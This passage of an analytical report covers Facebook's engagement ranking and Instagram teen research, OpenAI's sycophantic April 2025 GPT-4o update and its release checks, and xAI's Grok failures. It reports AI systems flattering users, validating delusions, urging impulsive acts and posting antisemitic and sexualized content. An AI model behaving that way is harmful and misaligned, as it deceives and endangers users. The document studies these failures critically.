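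Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. That is true, but the researchers had made the narrower claim that the formula rewarded divisive posts and that publishers and political parties were responding to the reward.

### Which fixes Facebook adopted

| Proposal | Decision |
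|---|---|
| Stop boosting posts for the comments and shares expected as they pass along a chain of reshares | Adopted for civic and health posts in spring 2020; Zuckerberg resisted a broad extension |
| Demote posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions | Adopted in April 2019, with unknown results |
| Reduce the weight of the angry reaction | Refused in 2019, adopted in 2020 |
| Remove the angry button | Not adopted |
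| Stop counting comments of a single character | Adopted in 2020 |

The first proposal had the best evidence behind it, because early tests showed that it reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, took it to Zuckerberg in 2020. She wrote afterward that he was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI to improve people's well-being, but two years later the company could reject a proposal to reduce harm because it lowered MSI.

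Facebook's experience with the angry reaction suggests that the tradeoff between reducing harmful content and keeping users active could be smaller than executives feared. Facebook cut the reaction's value from five likes to four in 2018, to one and a half in 2020, and to zero that September. Its data scientists then found that users were getting less misinformation and less graphic violence, while their overall activity was unaffected. Merrill and Oremus drew these figures from the Haugen documents. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that their article implied Facebook had singled out anger, when all five new emoji had received the extra weight. The objection is fair about Facebook's intentions, but it doesn't change what happened when Facebook removed the weight.

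Facebook had also misled the public about how much the new reactions counted. In 2017 it told the news site Mashable that it weighted them just "a little more than likes", when it was counting each as five likes.

Some safeguards failed for technical reasons. If the software classified a post as harmful, Facebook could halve its score. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. A typical post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as high as a billion, and halving such a score still left the post at the top of the feed.

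Facebook could act faster when its own usage figures fell. In April 2018 it found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook on Android phones each day, and by the end of September it had identified 11 countries for a different mix with more video. By contrast, it did not make the first cuts aimed at viral falsehoods until 2020. It did not announce until August 2021 that it was expanding tests of a feed that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

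### What executives said about teenagers

When asked about children and mental health at a congressional hearing in March 2021, Zuckerberg said that, according to the research Facebook had seen, using social apps to connect with others "can have positive mental-health benefits". In May, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small".

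*Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) compares these statements with Facebook's own studies. Top executives had reviewed the research, and staff had cited it in a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg. When two senators asked for Facebook's internal research in August 2021, the company sent six pages that did not include its studies, which it said it kept confidential to encourage frank discussion.

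Fairplay's *Research on Instagram and teens*, a summary by a group that campaigns against marketing to children, gives the size and methods of the main studies:

| Study | Participants | What researchers asked or measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | About 2,500 teenagers surveyed in the US and UK, and 40 in focus groups | Whether Instagram made them feel better or worse about themselves | About one in five British teenagers said worse |
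| November 2019 | 22,410 users of all ages in several countries | Whether Instagram had affected a problem they'd had in the past 30 days | Of teenage girls with body image problems, about a third said it made them worse |
| March and April 2020 | About 100,000 users in nine countries | How they compared themselves with others, and what they had seen on Instagram | People who saw more celebrities in their feeds made more negative comparisons |
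| February 2021 | 50,590 users in ten countries | How often they saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies or appearance | 37% of teenage girls said often or always |

Zuckerberg's answer to Congress was literally true, since many teenagers in these surveys did report benefits, and Mosseri could cite outside studies that found little link between social media use and depression. But both executives left out findings that their listeners would have wanted to hear. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who had publicly raised the issue, visited Facebook in January 2020 for a briefing on its efforts to reduce bullying and social pressure. He told the Journal that nobody there had suggested the company had "internal research showing a problem".

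### Meta's objection to the "one in three" figure

The best-known line in the documents came from a 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Within two weeks of the Journal's article, Facebook's head of research explained in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021) that the figure covered only girls who had already reported body image problems. Among these girls, 22% said Instagram made the problem better and 45.5% said it had no effect. On the other 11 issues in the survey, including loneliness, anxiety and sadness, more girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

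Raychoudhury was right about whom the figure covered. The Journal had mentioned that the slide was about girls "who experience the issues", but readers could easily miss this, and the slide's headline left it out. Facebook disclosed in *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, an annotated copy of the slides, that fewer than 150 teenage girls had answered the body image question. Michigan Public also reported that number.

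Even if the 150 respondents had been chosen at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 40%. A sample of that size is also too small to show reliably that more girls felt worse than felt better.

The Journal also reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram. In its notes on the October 2019 study, Facebook explained that the calculation left out teenagers who said none of their problems had started on Instagram. The two percentages came from 16 people, less than 1% of everyone surveyed.

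Raychoudhury also wrote that Instagram "helps many teens who are struggling", but if the November survey was too small and unrepresentative to show that Instagram harmed girls with poor body image, it couldn't show that Instagram helped lonely or anxious ones either. The objection about the 150 girls doesn't apply to the 2021 survey, which Raychoudhury's post did not discuss. That survey had more than 50,000 respondents and asked them about posts that made them feel worse, whether or not they had first reported a problem.

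### What the surveys can show about cause

Although the surveys are good evidence of what teenagers believed about Instagram, they don't reliably show how it affected them, because a girl who feels bad about her body can't know how she would have felt without the app. Facebook surveyed only Instagram users, so it had no comparison group. It also found that teenagers who were dissatisfied with their lives answered more negatively about other influences, so their unhappiness may explain some of what they said about Instagram.

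The 2020 study improved on this by combining people's answers with records of what they had seen. It still couldn't show whether seeing celebrities made people feel worse or whether people who already felt bad spent more time looking at celebrities.

Teenagers told Facebook in focus groups that the count of likes under their photos made them anxious. In a trial called Project Daisy, Facebook hid the counts and found about 2% less negative comparison but no improvement in overall well-being. It still gave all users the option to hide likes in May 2021, after executives argued to Zuckerberg that the press and parents would see it as a sign that Instagram cared. Mosseri publicly acknowledged that hiding likes had not much changed how people felt.

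Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies teenagers and technology, told Michigan Public that decades of large studies on young people's media use had found few correlations with well-being. But averages can hide harm to a vulnerable minority, which was the Facebook researchers' main concern. They wrote that most teenagers could manage the effects of comparing themselves with others.

Facebook had repeated reports from many teenage girls that Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. It did not have proof that the app was causing depression in teenage girls, and it did not know how far the app was to blame for how they felt. Executives could have told Congress about both the reports and the uncertainty.

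### The 2026 trials

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in the case of Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who had used social media compulsively since early childhood. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70% (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). Jurors sided with her 10 to 2 on every question about negligence and failure to warn (Good Morning America, 2026).

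Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reports that jurors found Meta liable and also found "malice, oppression, or fraud". The second finding requires more than carelessly overlooking a risk, whereas a company can be liable for failing to warn of a danger it should have known about, even if it didn't know. The verdict concerns one woman's injuries and doesn't settle how Instagram affects teenagers in general.

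Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported that the company filed a notice of appeal in July and would present its arguments later.

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that it had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms (Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026)). That finding made the case a more direct test of the company's assurances, though the case was largely about protecting children from sexual predators. In August, a judge added $567 million to address harms to young people.

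New Mexico won a much larger award in October, when a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about their privacy. *No corporation is too powerful* (Hendricks, 2026) reported the judge's finding that Facebook had kept making promises after its own employees warned that it couldn't keep them. That finding addresses what the company knew about its handling of personal data, not about the feed or teenagers' health. The jury in that case rejected the state's claim that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). Meta said it was confident of winning on appeal.

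The trial that might have revealed the most about the Instagram research ended in a settlement before the jury could decide what Meta had known. In August, a group of states told a federal jury in Oakland, California, that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to children's mental health, while Meta called its safety practices best-in-class (Law360's *Profits Won*). Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that the company consistently put profit ahead of safety. Meta settled the following week, before Zuckerberg was due to testify.

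Ortutay's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reported that 47 states had joined the settlement. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) later valued the settlement at up to $18 billion and reported that Meta had also settled with two teenagers whose cases were about to go before a second Los Angeles jury. Thousands of other lawsuits against social media companies were still pending.

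Under the agreement with the states, Meta will cap children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook and stop sending them notifications during school hours. It will also limit features that encourage social comparison, such as like counts, even though hiding those counts had not improved users' overall well-being in Project Daisy.

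## The April 2025 update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a version that was better at choosing what to remember about users and at solving problems in science and mathematics. The company also made "subtle changes to the way it responds", hoping to guide conversations toward productive outcomes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

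Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because ChatGPT had become sycophantic. It flattered users or agreed with them at the expense of the truth or the users' interests.

A claim that a model's personality has improved is hard to check, and neither Altman nor the release notes cited any test results. OpenAI had run several kinds of test. The numerical results were good, but some staff who had talked with the new version thought something was wrong with it, and OpenAI had to decide which evidence to trust.

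### Users' complaints and the rollback

Less than ten minutes after Altman's post, someone on X wrote that ChatGPT had been "feeling very yes-man like lately". Peters, in *OpenAI undoes its glaze-heavy ChatGPT update*, reports that Altman soon replied "yeah it glazes too much" ("glazing" is slang for lavish praise) and promised a fix.

Some of the flattery was for absurd business ideas. According to VentureBeat (2025), ChatGPT told a user that a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick was genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, report that ChatGPT told a user that opening a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. Their New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

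In a more worrying reply described by VentureBeat, GPT-4o praised the clarity and self-trust of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post from May 2, 2025, that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The posted examples can't show how common the behavior was, because people post the most extreme replies they get, and some of these users were trying to provoke such replies. OpenAI didn't give a rate either, but it said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a rare fault would have reached many of them.

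On Sunday, April 27, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o's personality too sycophantic and annoying. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing when Bing Chat launched, suggested that instructions alone could not easily undo flattery that training had built into a model. OpenAI started restoring an earlier version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

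Sources disagree about which version OpenAI restored, so it is unclear how much less flattering it was. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that OpenAI returned to its late March update, one of the versions Altman had just criticized, because it did not want to lose that update's gains in math, science and coding. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that OpenAI restored a version from November 2024. If Hill and Valentino-DeVries are right, the rollback left hundreds of millions of people with a milder form of the problem.

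### What each release check could find

In its May 2 post, OpenAI described four kinds of check that a new version of ChatGPT's model went through.

| Check | What OpenAI measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, especially on behavior |
| Expert testing | How the model came across to experienced staff who spent time talking with it | Some disliked the change in tone and style, and some said the behavior "felt" slightly off |
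| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether the model would help a malicious user, but also its answers about suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies, and patterns of use | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |

OpenAI supplied most of these results. The safety ranking and the finding about daily return come from Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

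OpenAI used its offline evaluations as a proxy for how useful a model would be, but none of the ones it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. A flattering model can do well on such tests because adding a compliment to a correct math answer doesn't make the answer wrong.

Staff called the expert testing "vibe checks". The testers knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, but they also relied on taste.

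The safety evaluations could block a release, but OpenAI had designed them mainly around users who want to do harm. Someone who asks for an opinion on a business plan isn't requesting anything forbidden, and a bad reply harms the user. OpenAI also had tests for deception and hallucination (the invention of facts), but it used them more to track progress than to block launches. It reserved red-teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new features, so the April update, which it expected to be fairly subtle, probably didn't get any.

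Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts the release with OpenAI's statement that "we build for safety at every step". The quotation comes from the company's Preparedness Framework, which deals with severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI could have followed the framework and still released a sycophantic model, although few ChatGPT users would have taken the statement to cover only severe dangers.

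Engineers had built many candidate versions of the update and kept the few with the best intelligence and safety scores for A/B tests. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the version staff called HH and were more likely to come back daily when using it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and by then the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

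Flattery that users enjoy can look like success in such a test. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation of the failure, says that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### How a reward for approval can produce flattery

To train a model for ChatGPT, OpenAI starts with a base model that has learned from a large body of text and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model replies to prompts, OpenAI scores the replies, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

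The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI has not said what the primary signal consists of or how much weight it gives each signal, but a simplified example shows how the weakening could work. Suppose there are only two signals, and the primary one has weight *w*:

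score = *w* × primary signal + (1 − *w*) × user approval

A user shares a bad business plan, and the model could give a candid reply or a flattering one. With invented values, the scores are:

| Reply | Primary signal | User approval | Score if *w* = 1 | Score if *w* = 0.8 | Score if *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

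The candid reply always has the higher primary score, but when *w* falls below 0.625, the flattering reply has the higher total and training pushes the model toward flattery. If two changes each lower *w* by 0.2, an engineer who tests them separately will find that the candid reply still has the higher total each time. The engineer will find the problem only by testing both changes together.

This matches OpenAI's account fairly well. OpenAI had combined the new reward with other changes, including changes to memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

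OpenAI called this an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put it more firmly, reporting that the teams who examined HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account describes training the same model without the thumbs-up reward to see whether the flattery disappears.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI had used these ratings in training before. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had collected the ratings for years but was apparently using them in this way for the first time. But OpenAI's first explanation had presented thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as an ordinary part of training. Perhaps the company had already used the ratings and first gave them a separate reward in this update.

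OpenAI rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings in training and then counted thumbs-up ratings in the A/B test, so the test was a poor check on the new reward. If users tend to reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in both. Counting comments had been a similarly poor way for Facebook to find out whether people's interactions were meaningful.

### What OpenAI knew before the release

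OpenAI acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The company's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, including users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person had. Altman forwarded the emails to several deputies and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that this put the new behavior "on our radar". The emails concerned earlier versions of the model, and a company with hundreds of millions of users presumably gets plenty of strange mail. Still, they show that the company's leaders knew of the general problem a month before the update.

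OpenAI also had some reason to be wary of treating frequent use as a sign of success. In the fall of 2024 its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed them, since unhappy people may use it more, but a rise in the number of users returning daily could still be a sign that some of them were doing badly.

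The warning closest to the decision came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member told the Times that the team had said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

The employees' account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not "explicitly flagged" sycophancy. Both could be true if the testers' formal comments mentioned only tone and the team used the word elsewhere. The employees were speaking months after the failure and may have remembered their unease as more specific than it had been. But OpenAI had a reason to describe the warning as vague. The Slack channel's dated record could settle how specific the warning was.

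Investigators may eventually see that record. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, reported that New York's attorney general demanded documents from OpenAI in June 2026 on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena covers sycophancy and the company's methods of keeping users engaged.

Lawsuits have so far provided more information about GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024 than about the April 2025 update. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman overruled the safety team and squeezed months of safety testing into one week. Lawyers for the family of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, have made a similar claim about the week of testing. These are plaintiffs' allegations, and they are not evidence of how long OpenAI tested the April 2025 update.

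According to TIME's report on the Raine case, OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines required the model to refuse conversations about self-harm. Before GPT-4o's launch, the company changed them so that the model would stay in the conversation without encouraging self-harm. OpenAI had therefore considered how ChatGPT should treat people in distress well before April 2025. But in its May 2 post, the company wrote that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been "a primary focus".

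Some employees had raised the issue even earlier. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

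### Whether OpenAI was right to trust the numbers

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good evaluations and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team checked the update after the A/B tests. If they are right, the team was objecting to a version that had already won those tests.

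There is a good case for OpenAI's decision to release the update despite specialists' misgivings. A handful of specialists are not typical users, and a team responsible for a chatbot's tone may be uneasy about any change to it. Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, said after the rollback that some users had enjoyed the new personality and found it useful for brainstorming. If one tester's bad feeling could stop a release, OpenAI might never release anything. Unlike Cruise, which could not undo an injury, OpenAI could also reverse a mistake within days, as it did with this update.

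OpenAI's numbers did not measure the problem the testers had raised. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 90% of good updates and 90% of flattering ones do well in an A/B test. A good result then doesn't help tell them apart. Now suppose that testers feel uneasy about 20% of good updates and 60% of flattering ones. They would often be wrong, but their unease would still triple the odds that an update is flattering. OpenAI has not disclosed how often its testers had raised false alarms. But people tend to like flattery, so OpenAI had little reason to think that an A/B test based on liking would catch it.

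Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. That seems right about this release, though OpenAI didn't have to choose between them, because it could have measured the problem the testers described. Staff could have written a few hundred prompts for which agreement would be the wrong response, given them to the old and new versions, and compared the answers.

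OpenAI would not have had to invent a test for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own. By the time VentureBeat reported the rollback, an outside developer, Tim Duffy, had created a public benchmark called syco-bench. Delaying the update by a week to run a test would have done OpenAI little harm, since it considered the update subtle.

This criticism doesn't depend much on hindsight, because testers had reported a problem before the release that no existing test measured. OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call".

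### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B test results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try new versions early. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

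Outsiders can check the last promise most easily, and OpenAI has kept about half of it. Its release notes now describe small changes of tone that it might once have made without announcing them. But the notes on 2026 updates to the default model's style describe improvements and list no known limitations. OpenAI did list limitations in 2025 when it updated its voice mode and launched the o3-pro model.

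In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back another update, a new version of its o4-mini model, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. This suggests that monitoring after release had improved, but the problem had still got through the checks before release.

The best evidence that later models flattered people less comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025). OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of messages that resembled real conversations and might draw out a sycophantic reply. GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better), the standard version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, the standard GPT-5 was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

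These are large improvements, but OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. A model trained this way may become less sycophantic in general, or it may mainly learn to avoid the kinds of flattery that lower its score. The A/B figures are more convincing because they cover ordinary conversations, though they would also miss any flattery that OpenAI's method doesn't detect. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with that summer's GPT-4o, so the figures don't show how sycophantic the April version had been.

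During the April scandal, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies dangers from AI, argued that people were complaining because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". Stewart also argued that later systems would flatter people more skillfully.

Outside researchers found improvements in a related area, how ChatGPT responds to users with mental health problems. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found GPT-5 much better in simulated mental health crises, though it still handled feelings of addiction to chatbots poorly. The same month, OpenAI reported that a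 further update had reduced inadequate responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. These results are encouraging, but a chatbot can respond well to someone in crisis and still overpraise other users' ideas.

Many users disliked the change. Some found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon made it warmer, adding touches such as "Good question". *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company as announcing that "internal tests show no rise in sycophancy". Unlike the April announcement, this statement referred to tests of the relevant behavior, but it gave no figures.

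OpenAI was still under pressure to make ChatGPT more engaging. In October 2025, Turley told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that listed a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year among its goals. In March 2026, OpenAI had to update its GPT-5.3 Instant model to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…" in its replies. Though not flattery, these phrases keep a conversation going, which was one of Model Behavior's complaints about HH.

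OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and that some of them objected strongly, partly because they found its replacement cold. According to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Greek newspaper To Vima, another reason for the removal was that officials found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, as they had said in internal meetings. The Decoder's summary of the same article adds that GPT-4o had received credit for large increases in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025.

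## xAI's Grok

OpenAI had test results when it released its flattering update. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, offered no such evidence when Musk announced in July 2025 that its chatbot Grok had improved. Grok has its own app and also replies to posts on X, Musk's social network, formerly called Twitter. Four days after the announcement, Grok was praising Hitler on X. Around the end of the year, it produced millions of sexualized images there, many made from photographs of real women and children.

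### "We have improved @Grok significantly"

Musk has long described Grok as "maximally truth-seeking". Fortune (2025) reported that he attributed this to Grok's having fewer guardrails than some competitors. Grok also had an "Unhinged Mode", whose responses xAI said were "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive".

On July 4, 2025, Musk wrote on X that Grok had improved significantly and that users should notice a difference. He did not specify what had changed (Amin, 2025, *Did You Try ‘Improved’ Grok?*), and he gave no test results. Over that holiday weekend, xAI edited Grok's system prompt to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The instruction added that such claims should be well substantiated.

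On July 8 Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", a failure much like Tay's nine years earlier. xAI deleted some of the posts and temporarily took the chatbot offline. The company said that day that it was "training only truth-seeking" and that X's millions of users helped it find faults quickly, CBS News reported.

### Three explanations in four days

Musk first said, on July 9, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. xAI apologized late on July 11 and gave a different cause. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed an update containing "deprecated code", or old code that should no longer have been in use, which changed the instructions sent to the model. xAI said the instructions were to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to be afraid of offending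 people who are politically correct. Such instructions will tend to make a chatbot give extremist replies to extremist posts.

Maginative reported that the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and was active for 16 hours. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. But on July 12 Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". If he was right, the update brought out a tendency the model already had, and removing the old code would not have eliminated it.

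The dates also cast doubt on xAI's account. Amin's article, which reported that Grok was blaming "Jewish execs", appeared on the evening of July 6, California time, more than a day before the update, so the update can't have caused those replies. The instruction about politically incorrect claims might have, since xAI was editing the system prompt that weekend, but nobody outside the company can separate the instruction's effect from the model's own tendencies.

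It is not publicly known how xAI tested either change before release. In August, a month after the antisemitic posts, xAI published a model card for Grok 4, its newest model, with results on refusals, honesty and political bias.

### Earlier failures that xAI blamed on changed instructions

xAI had already blamed altered instructions for two public failures that year.

| Failure in 2025 | Cause xAI gave | What xAI did or promised |
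|---|---|---|
| February: Grok ignored sources saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation | A change by an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI | Reversed the change |
| May: Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | An "unauthorized modification" | Restored the old instructions; promised to publish them, tighten review and monitor Grok around the clock |
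| July: Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler | An update containing old code, active for 16 hours | Removed the code and updated the published instructions |

The February failure is the most direct evidence against the claim that Grok seeks the truth, because someone at xAI had instructed it to disregard unwelcome sources about the company's owner. If xAI's explanation is accurate, one employee was able to change the chatbot's answers to the public.

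At about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, someone changed Grok's instructions. Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* that Grok then replied to dozens of posts with information about a supposed white genocide, even when the posts were about something else. xAI said the change had circumvented its existing review process, according to Neowin, but did not disclose who was responsible. The Decoder noted that this explanation resembled the one xAI gave in February.

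### Whether the repeated cause was a missed signal

xAI has a reasonable defense. Editing the instructions is the quickest way to change a chatbot's behavior, so "changed instructions" could describe many unrelated failures, and these three changes had little in common. xAI also blamed the first two on individuals, and limiting who can edit the instructions is a sensible response to that. Such limits would not stop a faulty update the company had approved, and xAI did not call the July update unauthorized.

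By the end of May, xAI knew that a few lines of text could alter Grok's public replies within hours, and that it had twice failed to catch such a change beforehand. It could have tested every change, whoever wrote it, on a fixed set of questions about subjects such as race, religion and Hitler. xAI has not said whether it had such a test in July. The earlier failures gave no particular reason to expect antisemitism, but they showed clearly enough that xAI needed to check changes before release. On the public evidence, xAI either missed this or acted on it badly.

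xAI's May promises did some good. Because the company had put Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, outsiders could find the line about politically incorrect claims and object to it there, as eWeek reported. It is less clear that the promised monitoring helped, since the July update stayed active for 16 hours.

### Safeguards for images

xAI's image generator, Grok Imagine, came with a "spicy mode" for adult content. Musk had said that eliminating child sexual exploitation was his "priority #1", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire*.

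X had to make more formal statements under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material on its platform a "highly adversarial area" but classified its spread as a "low risk item" on the grounds that it had the necessary controls. Vergnolle argues that X should have covered Grok, since the chatbot is either part of X or closely tied to it.

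These reports are not technical tests, and Grok's absence from them doesn't prove that xAI never tested the image editor, though little is publicly known about what it tested. The results in the Grok 4 model card would have been of limited help in predicting the misbehavior, since a model can do well on written questions about honesty and bias and still comply with a request to undress a stranger in a photograph.

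### Three million images in 11 days

On December 29, 2025, X began offering a feature for altering real photographs with Grok, Newswav reported. Anyone could take a picture from another person's post, ask Grok to remove the clothes, and share the result on X.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X through January 8. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualized, from which CCDH estimated a total of about 3 million.

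CCDH also estimated that 23,000 images appeared to show children. The estimate is based on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging ages would widen the range. Since the true number could be below 23,000 and some sexualized images may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, the estimate doesn't show that 23,000 is a minimum count of such material, as Vergnolle treats it.

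A separate count lends some support to the larger figure. The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. CCDH's figure for women was almost 2 million over a slightly longer period.

In January, Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and that it would "refuse to produce anything illegal". He said xAI would immediately fix the bug if "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts produced something unexpected. His denial didn't cover sexualized images of clothed children, and his assurance about illegal content didn't cover fake pictures of real women in bikinis in places where those are legal. Hacking can't explain most of the images, because users got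 them with plain requests of a few words. X later had to add a block on editing real people into bikinis.

### What staff had reported

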